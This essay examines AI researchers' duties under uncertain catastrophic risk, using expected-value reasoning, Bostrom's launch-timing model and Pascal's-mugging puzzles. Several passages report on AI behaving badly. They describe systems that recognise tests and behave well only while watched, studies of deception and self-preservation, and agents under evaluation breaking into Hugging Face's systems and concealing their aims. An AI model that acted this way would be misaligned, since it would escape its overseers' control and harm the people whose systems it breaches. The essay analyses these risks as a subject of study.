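# What AI researchers owe when the danger of their own work is uncertain

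## The question and the argument behind it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that their work could contribute to a catastrophe, perhaps even the end of humanity, and many others have heard this claim from colleagues, critics or their own employers. Nobody can say how likely such a catastrophe is. It is a question in applied ethics what researchers owe to everyone else given that uncertainty, and some of them have had to answer it in practice. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Their companies went on building more capable systems. Others have quit, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

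The question applies most directly to capabilities researchers, who work to make AI systems able to do more. Many of them work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Others work at universities, and the labs can adopt the methods they publish. The question also applies to safety researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm those systems can do, because the two kinds of work overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, and a lab that trusts its safety team may release a stronger model sooner.

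A catastrophe is a harm on a very large scale, though writers define the threshold differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. The definition of loss of control in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a loss of $100 billion need not kill anyone, so we cannot infer the probability of extinction from the probability of catastrophe.

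A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past superhuman AI systems to count, so a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at some percentage is reporting a credence. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Häggström's example is a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Its expected value is 0.99 times the value of five minutes, minus 0.01 times the value of four lives, and almost anyone would tell the driver to wait.

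Häggström argues that releasing a powerful AI model differs from the jump in three ways. There is no reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since a model can do much more good than saving five minutes but puts eight billion lives at risk. And the driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint. That seems right about consent but less obvious about the other two. An unknown probability may turn out to be negligible, and a larger benefit, taken alone, favours going ahead. Much depends on whether the possible loss has grown more than the possible gain.

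These features also make the question hard. If the danger is real, carelessness could lead to an existential catastrophe, and if it is not, people who hold back will have delayed medicines and wealth for nothing. There are no earlier cases to consult, and nobody would be able to learn from the mistake after such a catastrophe. Experts also dispute its probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are unusually ambiguous. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. It uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the position of a government that may do harm by acting on thin evidence and may leave society exposed by waiting for more. A researcher who has to choose a project this year is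 in a similar position, though one inside a frontier lab may know things that no government does.

### The case for catastrophic risk, and the doubts

Häggström and Grace (2022) outline the basic case for existential risk from AI in much the same way, though Grace does so in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to look for weaknesses in it. They argue that people can build machines, perhaps soon, that far surpass humans at the kinds of thinking that bring power. In their account, developers do not know how to give such a machine the goals they intend, and a machine with other goals would have reason to gather resources and resist interference, since both help with nearly any aim. Häggström adds that tests may miss the problem, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a system that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. If all this is right, humans could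 lose control of their future and might not survive.

Critics have questioned every step of the argument. Grace points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A machine that tidied a house by following a huge number of fixed if-then rules would have a goal in a loose sense, but it would not tend to look for new ways to achieve it or seize power to do so. Buyers might well prefer such a machine to a relentless maximiser that they could not safely direct. Imperfect goals may also be good enough. People mostly live with the differences in their values, and a machine that learned human values as well as existing machines learn faces might have values that people could tolerate. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Other critics object to the style of argument. *Why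 They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky partly to whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content. Huamani notes that sceptics have also suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

The evidence has changed since 2022. Companies now build AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, so any doubt that rested on weak demand for agents is now much weaker, though the doubt about relentless maximising is not. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible". The evidence leans towards the danger, but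 much of it comes from artificial settings. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal (one in conflict with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The Panel, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, said the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The Panel did not predict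 a severe loss of control, but it did not find its own uncertainty reassuring either. The early steps of the basic case therefore have real support, but the last step, from a breach that people stopped to a loss of control that nobody can reverse, still rests mostly on theory.

### The argument in five premises

Even someone who accepts the basic case needs several more steps to reach the duties of an individual researcher. Häggström supplies most of them for AI companies and their leaders. Extended to the people who work for them, the argument has five premises:

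1. The work may contribute to a catastrophe.
2. The harm would be so large that even a modest chance of it carries great weight.
3. Those who impose such a risk on others must find out about it and show it to be acceptable.
4. A person's contribution counts although others would do the same work.
5. So researchers must inquire, take precautions, speak out, refuse certain work or leave.

Premise 1 has to mean more than a bare possibility, because almost any act might contribute to a catastrophe. In Häggström's example, a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, but nobody concludes that drivers have a duty to study such risks before they set out. The work must be connected to the danger in a way that a reasonable person would take seriously. That connection is direct for someone who trains autonomous agents at a frontier lab, less direct for a university theorist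 whose results the labs might one day use, and possibly absent for someone who improves software for reading X-rays.

The natural support for premise 2 is expected value, since a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can still be a large number. The strength of this support depends on whether "modest" means a chance of a few per cent or one in a trillion. Häggström thinks such calculations deserve very serious weight, but when the probability is very small, he declines to call a risk forbidden on their basis alone. The calculation should also include the benefits, since advanced AI might help to prevent other disasters. The premise therefore gives a strong reason against the work, but stronger reasons could outweigh it.

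Premise 3 puts the burden of proof on developers. Without it, researchers could wait for critics to prove the danger, and the critics might not manage to before the catastrophe. Häggström wants developers to demonstrate convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small, partly because they expose other people to it without asking them and partly because they know more. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, had already argued from much more ordinary cases that knowing more gives researchers a personal duty. In one example, a model learned from patient data that people with asthma are less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The data were accurate, but the asthmatics survived because hospitals put them in intensive care, and a hospital that trusted the model might have sent them home. The people who buy such systems usually cannot see the flaw. Dent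 therefore held that researchers must reflect on what could go wrong and tell those who rely on them, and that the size and severity of a possible harm can justify extra scrutiny. So a duty of this kind does not depend on any theory about superhuman machines. The catastrophic case is harder because nobody has a good way to demonstrate that the risk is small. A team can check a medical model against what happened to the patients, but it has no such record for an event that has never occurred.

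Premise 4 moves the argument from companies to individuals. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer in this sense is usually an organisation with many employees, most of whom it could replace. If one engineer's refusal changes nothing, perhaps only the organisation has the duty. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, someone else will" among the explanations of what AI companies do, but denies that an explanation is automatically an excuse. He thinks that this reasoning, combined with commercial pressure, amounts to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. The comparison fits companies better than their staff, because a lab that holds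 back may slow the race, while an engineer who holds back may simply be replaced. Someone who rejects premise 4 can still think that firms and governments have heavy obligations, but needs another reason to extend them to the engineer.

Premise 5, the conclusion, covers acts that involve very different sacrifices. Spending a week reading the evidence is a small sacrifice, and even a small credence in catastrophe can justify it. Resigning may end a researcher's career, and the resignation of a good safety researcher might even raise the risk, so it needs far more support from the other premises. A researcher can consistently accept the argument as a case for inquiry and reject it as a case for quitting.

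### Four questions that people run together

People debating this argument often mix up whether the claims of danger are true, whether they deserve attention, whether the work is permissible, and whether the person doing it is to blame.

Whether a claim is true depends on the facts, whatever anyone believes. Whether it deserves attention depends on the evidence so far, the stakes and what else competes for attention. Timnit Gebru, whom *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites as a prominent critic, has questioned how much serious attention worries about existential risk deserve. Someone could share that doubt and still accept that extinction is possible. Whether the work was permissible depends on whether its risk, as people could reasonably judge it at the time, was acceptable given the benefits and the people exposed to it. Blame depends on what the particular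 person knew, what they could have found out and what choices they had.

The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, shows how the answers can differ. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, had some lingering worry that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but the worry deserved attention, and three physicists studied it. Their report found ignition very unlikely but closed by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström takes this to show that those in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. However, the report is dated 1946, so it is evidence of what the three physicists still doubted a year after the test, and only indirect evidence of what anyone thought before it.

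Whether the test was permissible is open to argument. Defenders can appeal to the consensus among the physicists and to the war. Critics can answer that a few officials had no right to accept, on everyone's behalf, even a tiny chance of ending all life. The fact that the catastrophe didn't happen does not settle the matter, just as a safe arrival would not vindicate the taxi driver. If the critics are right, a director who had seen the calculations and brushed the remaining doubts aside would deserve a good deal of blame, while a machinist who shaped parts for the device and had never heard of the problem would deserve little or none, although both helped cause the explosion. Someone whose act was permissible can also deserve blame. Even if the test was justified, a physicist who had worked on it and refused to look at the calculation would have been at fault.

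Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research into such risks. No disaster followed, so the worst fear about GPT-4 was mistaken. Whether OpenAI was entitled to take the risk depends on what its staff had good reason to believe on the day of release, and the people who trained and tested the model may each have known different things.

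## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe by expected value

Premise 2 holds that even a modest chance of an enormous harm carries great weight. The simplest defence of it is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability. Häggström calculates that if a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is a terrible toll for a single product.

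He also uses the taxi to show that some risks are too small to matter. If the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash instead of the jump, no passenger would have reason to object, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. The highest acceptable risk for a new AI model is therefore somewhere above 10⁻³⁰. We cannot work out where from the figure of 8,000 deaths alone, because it measures only the harm, and we also need to know what people would gain by running the risk.

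### The break-even probability

Let B be the benefit if a project goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against what would happen without the project. Let p be the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of going ahead is then (1 − p)B − pL. The project breaks even when this equals zero, that is, when B = p(B + L), so the break-even probability is

p* = B / (B + L).

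The project does more good than harm in expectation only if the probability of catastrophe is below p*, which depends only on the ratio of the benefit B to the loss L. If the benefit is a hundredth of the loss, p* is about one in a hundred.

Suppose that each person in the taxi has 40 years left to live and values a minute saved as much as any other minute of life. Then B is five minutes, L is about 21 million minutes, and p* is one in 4.2 million. The driver's 1% is about 42,000 times too high.

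An AI system that would save 80 million lives if all went well, more than the number of people who die in a year from all causes, has a p* of about 1% (80 million divided by 8,080 million, with L at 8 billion lives). Häggström's risk of one in a million is far below that threshold, since it means 8,000 expected deaths against almost 80 million lives saved. A slightly better chatbot, whose benefits are worth perhaps 800 lives, has a p* of one in ten million, so the same risk is ten times too high. The 8,000 expected deaths are therefore enough to reject a trivial product, but they don't settle whether a very valuable one is worth the risk. Häggström declines to say exactly how large the benefit would have to be, partly because decision theorists still dispute whether such multiplications are valid when the probability is tiny.

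### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected toll of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. The break-even probability for the system that saves 80 million lives drops from 1% to about one in 125 million.

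This comparison is lopsided, however, because it weighs a benefit to people now alive against a loss to everyone who will ever live. If future people count in the loss, they must count in the benefit too, and advanced AI might protect them from pandemics, nuclear war or other threats. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving those threats without the project and a 91% chance with it, provided that the AI itself does not cause a catastrophe. The project then breaks even when (1 − p) × 91% = 90%, which makes p* about 1.1%. This result is the same whether there would be 10¹⁶ future people or 10³⁰. If the project raised the chance of survival only from 90% to 90.01%, p* would be about one in 9,000.

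Counting future generations therefore makes the test far stricter for projects that only make present people healthier or richer, but not necessarily for projects that would make humanity much safer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, with the other risks humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

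Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions, but has come to consider it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. He thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. That position avoids a long dispute about unborn people, but it makes the expected-value calculation depend much more on the possible benefits to people alive today.

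### The Faust parameter

People can also name their own p* directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, and was replying to people who thought the company should not have built its language models.

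Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. He thought a model clever enough to be frightening would also be clever enough to prove theorems that people cannot, and perhaps to explain consciousness or what came before the Big Bang. He also distrusted the certainty of those who wanted to stop. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were protecting the world, but they made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, which increased the use of fossil fuels and worsened climate change. Enforcing a ban has its own dangers, and he pointed to the surveillance and imprisonment that came with the war on drugs.

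With a Faust parameter of 2%, the break-even formula requires B to be one forty-ninth of L. If L is 8 billion lives, the answers to the great questions must be worth about 163 million lives. Someone who loves mathematics may think they are, but a farmer who would bear the same risk might not sacrifice one village for a theory of quantum gravity. The 2% risk was also accepted for the complete set of answers, so each answer found safely leaves less to gain from the next gamble.

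Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), where his actual estimate also happened to be about 2%. This was his credence that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity, and he put the risk of existential catastrophe this century from all causes far above 2%. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". His conclusion follows naturally from his numbers, since the chances of AI destroying and saving humanity roughly cancel and the other benefits remain. A researcher who accepts the same reasoning but puts the chance of destruction at 10% and the chance of rescue at 2% should want to stop.

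Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. He does not state his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time, because if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten releases and passes 50% at the 35th. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting the risk of each to about one in 1,700.

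The formula holds only if the risks of each release are independent. If the 2% is instead the chance that this whole way of building AI is deadly, and the first release would reveal whether it is, the total risk stays at 2% however many releases follow. The actual risk probably falls between these two cases. Surviving a release is some evidence that similar models are safe, but weaker evidence about a much more capable successor, whose risk could well be higher than 2%.

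Repetition also exposes a problem with expected value itself. Suppose that each release carries a 2% risk of extinction and, if it goes well, makes the world one forty-ninth better than before. Each release then breaks even in expected value. But accepting 35 of them means accepting a 51% chance of extinction in exchange for a 49% chance of a world about twice as good. Many people who would not worry about one such release would refuse the whole series if offered it at the start.

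### A procedure for the individual scientist

A Faust parameter sums up a person's attitude to AI as a whole, whereas researchers usually have to decide about one project or one paper. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, examined a method for such decisions. A dual-use problem, in his sense, arises when someone can influence the creation or spread of a scientific result that has both good and bad uses, when whatever makes the good uses likelier also makes the bad ones likelier, and when it is unclear what is right. His procedure has five steps:

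1. Identify the possible outcomes of each option.
2. Combine them into possible states of the world.
3. Estimate the value and the probability of each state.
4. Calculate the expected value of each option.
5. Choose the option with the highest expected value.

Douglas gives the example of a scientist who could find out how to make a flu virus spread between people through the air. The knowledge would have a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of helping terrorists kill 100,000 people. If the scientist does nothing, neither will happen.

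| State of the world | Net lives saved | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.025 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−2,500** |

The project loses 2,500 lives in expectation, so the scientist should not do it, even though a vaccine is ten times as likely as an attack. If the chance of an attack were below 2.5%, the scientist should go ahead. In real cases, somebody else might make the discovery anyway, which would make abandoning the project a gamble too. Scientists also usually have more than two options, such as publishing only part of the work or restricting who can read it.

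Douglas then asks how far we would have to depart from the procedure if six criticisms of it were sound. Two of them are that no single measure captures everything that matters and that the probabilities are often guesses. A count of lives, for example, would give no weight to an AI takeover that killed nobody but permanently ended human control. Douglas would amend the procedure so that the scientist calculates with the best measure available but treats the result as an imperfect indicator. The scientist may then depart from the result to account for something the measure misses, or because the probabilities for one option are much less certain than those for another.

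Two more criticisms are that the people doing the calculation may be biased, for instance by their own interests or by a failure to grasp harms to very large numbers, and that a careful calculation takes time and expertise they could use elsewhere. Douglas responds by separating a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The right act may still be the one with the highest expected value, even if scientists do better by following a simple rule or leaving hard cases to an expert committee. If people tend to underestimate the chance of the very worst outcomes, the rule can give those outcomes extra weight. Such bias matters at a frontier lab, where the people who estimate the danger may also own shares in the company.

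The last two criticisms count against expected value even as a criterion. One is that it may be reasonable to avoid risk for its own sake. If publishing a result has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a separate 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is zero, the same as keeping quiet, yet keeping quiet may seem better. The other is that an agent's relation to the harm may matter. Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow it, and worse to intend it than to foresee it, and they put most of the blame for a terrorist attack on the terrorists. Douglas suggests keeping expected value as a default, so that anyone who wants to give a harm more or less weight must argue for it.

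Appealing to other people's wrongdoing can help an AI researcher if criminals later misuse a method the researcher published. It helps little if the danger is that the system itself escapes control, because that could cause harm without any later wrongdoing. Douglas concedes that his amended approach bears little resemblance to the original procedure. Two researchers could follow the amended approach and still reach opposite decisions, but they could at least see whether they disagree about a probability, a value or a weight.

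### The lives that delay would cost

In Douglas's flu example, doing nothing has a value of zero, but critics of caution deny that this is true of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might cure both.

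In his simplest model, humanity must choose between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The model assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch doesn't cause extinction, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A launch with an extinction risk of x therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or if the risk is below 97%. The break-even formula gives the same answer, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

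The 97% threshold depends heavily on the centuries of extra life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. If people discount future years at 3% a year, as Bostrom also considers, it falls to 44%, because most of those 1,400 years are too far off to count for much. (If life after the launch were also much better than life now, discounting could instead favour an earlier launch.) Bostrom also allows for risk aversion by valuing each extra year of life a little less than the one before, but the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics is mild. Someone with that degree of caution would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life, which is probably more risk than most people would accept.

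The choice between now and never is also artificial, since developers could wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at an annual rate m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The initial risk of extinction, p₀, shrinks by a fixed fraction g each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the equivalent continuous rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

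t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

years, or at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays, in years:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A long delay is worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. When progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting often causes more deaths than it prevents. In many of these cases, the risk at launch is still high. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%.

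The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Using 0.8% in the formula lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to nearly twenty. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay is somewhere between the two.

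Matthew Barnett makes a less technical case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026). He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay for a single point. Counting lives supports both judgements. Lowering the risk by ten points saves 800 million expected lives, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. Lowering it by one point saves 80 million, far fewer than the roughly 620 million who would die in a decade (Barnett says nearly a billion). On this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.8 points. The count is as unfavourable to delay as it can be, because it assumes AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived.

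The dispute then depends on how much safer a year's pause would make AI. Barnett thinks it would help very little. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that a pause would interrupt this process. But engineers could learn from a plane crash because they were still alive afterwards. The lesson applies to AI only if its early failures are small and resemble the later ones. In January 2026, Barnett also saw no empirical basis for suspecting that current models were faking their good behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer has weakened that part of his case, and the UN panel afterwards warned of agents that conceal what they do.

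Bostrom thinks that the value of a pause depends on its timing. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, they can test it and use it to speed up their safety work, so he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and much less after that. He summarizes his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then wait briefly before releasing it fully. This requires them to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company may be only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time to pause on its own. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into secret military programmes, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

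Another reply is that caution about the most dangerous systems need not hold up medicine. A commenter on *The costs of caution* argued that slowing down large language models is compatible with rapid progress on medical AI, though another answered that an AI system skilled at designing viruses would also be extremely dangerous. In *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reject separating medical AI from general AI for a different reason. They think the world economy is too small to support transformative new treatments, and specialised research tools will not change this. Barnett gives the example of the MRI scanner. More medical research in 1925 could not have brought it into wide use, because it needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. If they are right, general AI could save many lives that medical AI alone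 could not. But hospitals and factories can keep growing during a pause, so a year's pause might delay the cures by less than a year.

Bostrom's models and Barnett's count both leave out future generations. Barnett does so partly because nobody can predict effects over such long periods, and partly because he thinks AIs that killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. On his view, they would kill the 8 billion people alive, but intelligent life would continue. His second reason depends on whether the AIs would be conscious and would value anything worth having, which nobody knows.

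Bostrom's reason is different, since much of his earlier work stressed the importance of future people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that this restriction, together with a focus on well-being, leaves out what living people want. Many care about what happens after their own deaths, and few would take a serious risk of dying soon to live for a thousand years. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Others made the same point in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One critic wrote that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer in advance, because if only the living matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, a huge gamble will inevitably look good. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the restriction all things considered, and was working out what one component of a more complex moral view would imply. That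 is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that a researcher cannot treat the 97% as a conclusion about what to do.

Including future generations does not always favour delay either. In Binder's model, waiting makes sense as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other dangers lower the chance of surviving until launch. Suppose a launch now has a 90% chance of going well and ten years of work would raise this to 91%, which is the trade Barnett refuses. If other existential risks amount to 0.05% a year, they would reduce the chance of success by about half a percentage point over the decade, less than the one point gained, so humanity should wait. At 0.2% a year, they would reduce it by about 1.8 points, so humanity should launch now.

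## When a probability is too small to act on

If ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, anyone who lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would save 1,000 lives in expectation. Nobody could detect so small a change, but an expected-value calculation ranks it above rescuing 900 people from a burning building. Critics of AI safety often complain that its arguments rest on this kind of arithmetic. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* reports that the journalist Dylan Matthews made this complaint after attending a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. People there told him that reducing the risk from AI mattered enormously however small the chance of success. Matthews objected that this would require us to tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, which nobody can do. He called the argument a case of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that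 grew out of Pascal's wager.

### The wager and the mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," he wrote, in a passage that Kosonen (2022) quotes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Heaven has infinite value in this expected-value calculation, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that God exists would outweigh every earthly pleasure. But the same is true of every rival god who might reward different believers with eternal bliss, so Pascal cannot use the calculation to choose which one to worship.

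Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) produces a similar result without infinities. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back 100 the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks the chance of getting the 100 livres is perhaps one in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal's credence falls faster than the promise grows, so he still keeps his wallet.

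The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead of money. Pascal values every such day equally and thinks his wallet is worth one of them. He puts the probability that the mugger has the powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days for a wallet worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

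Pascal's mistake may have been to give every promise the same credence, regardless of its size. If his credence had fallen at least tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, no offer would have tempted him. The programmer Bram Cohen suggests a more practical answer in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. If people paid everyone who told such a story, con artists would soon take all their money, so Pascal should save his for a claimant with some evidence. That is good advice for dealing with strangers, but it does not help when nobody is lying and the probability really is tiny. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to published estimates of how many people could live on Earth in the future instead of to magic.

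### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a version without the doubtful stranger. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night. Stopping after ten trades would have given a 99% chance of ten billion years.

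Each trade looks like an improvement, so the last ticket seems better than the first. Accepting this means accepting fanaticism, the view that any probability of a good or bad outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a certainty if the outcome is large enough. Anyone who disagrees must either say that somewhere in the series no increase in the prize could make up for a 0.1% drop in its probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Few people want to deny that, so they usually take the first option and defend it by limiting how much value can count or by ignoring probabilities below some threshold.

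Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or on research into an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful minds. A fanatic must fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds the opposite answer intuitive but distrusts that intuition, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger results than accepting it. For example, which of two acts is better today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither act can affect them.

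Kosonen imagines a worse bargain. Satan offers Pascal a coin flip on behalf of humanity. If the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers fifty years of excruciating pain, and then Satan returns with the same offer, up to 20 million times. The chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than the observable universe has atoms. If it does, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal multiplies the payoff by its probability and accepts.

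Fanaticism wouldn't clearly favour caution about AI either. Someone who accepted it would have to weigh a tiny chance that AI destroys humanity against a tiny chance that AI creates 10³⁰ blissful minds, and the answer would depend on which speculative number was larger.

Fanatics can also lose money for nothing, as Kosonen explains in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025). Suppose a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and n flips create 2ⁿ happy lives. The expected number of lives is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is infinite, so a fanatic prefers this game to any finite number of lives. Now suppose the fanatic plays a slightly better game, which always creates one extra life. Afterwards, the fanatic would pay $100 to swap the result, however good, for the original game. Knowing this in advance, the fanatic would pay $50 to rule out the swap, even though declining it later would be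 free.

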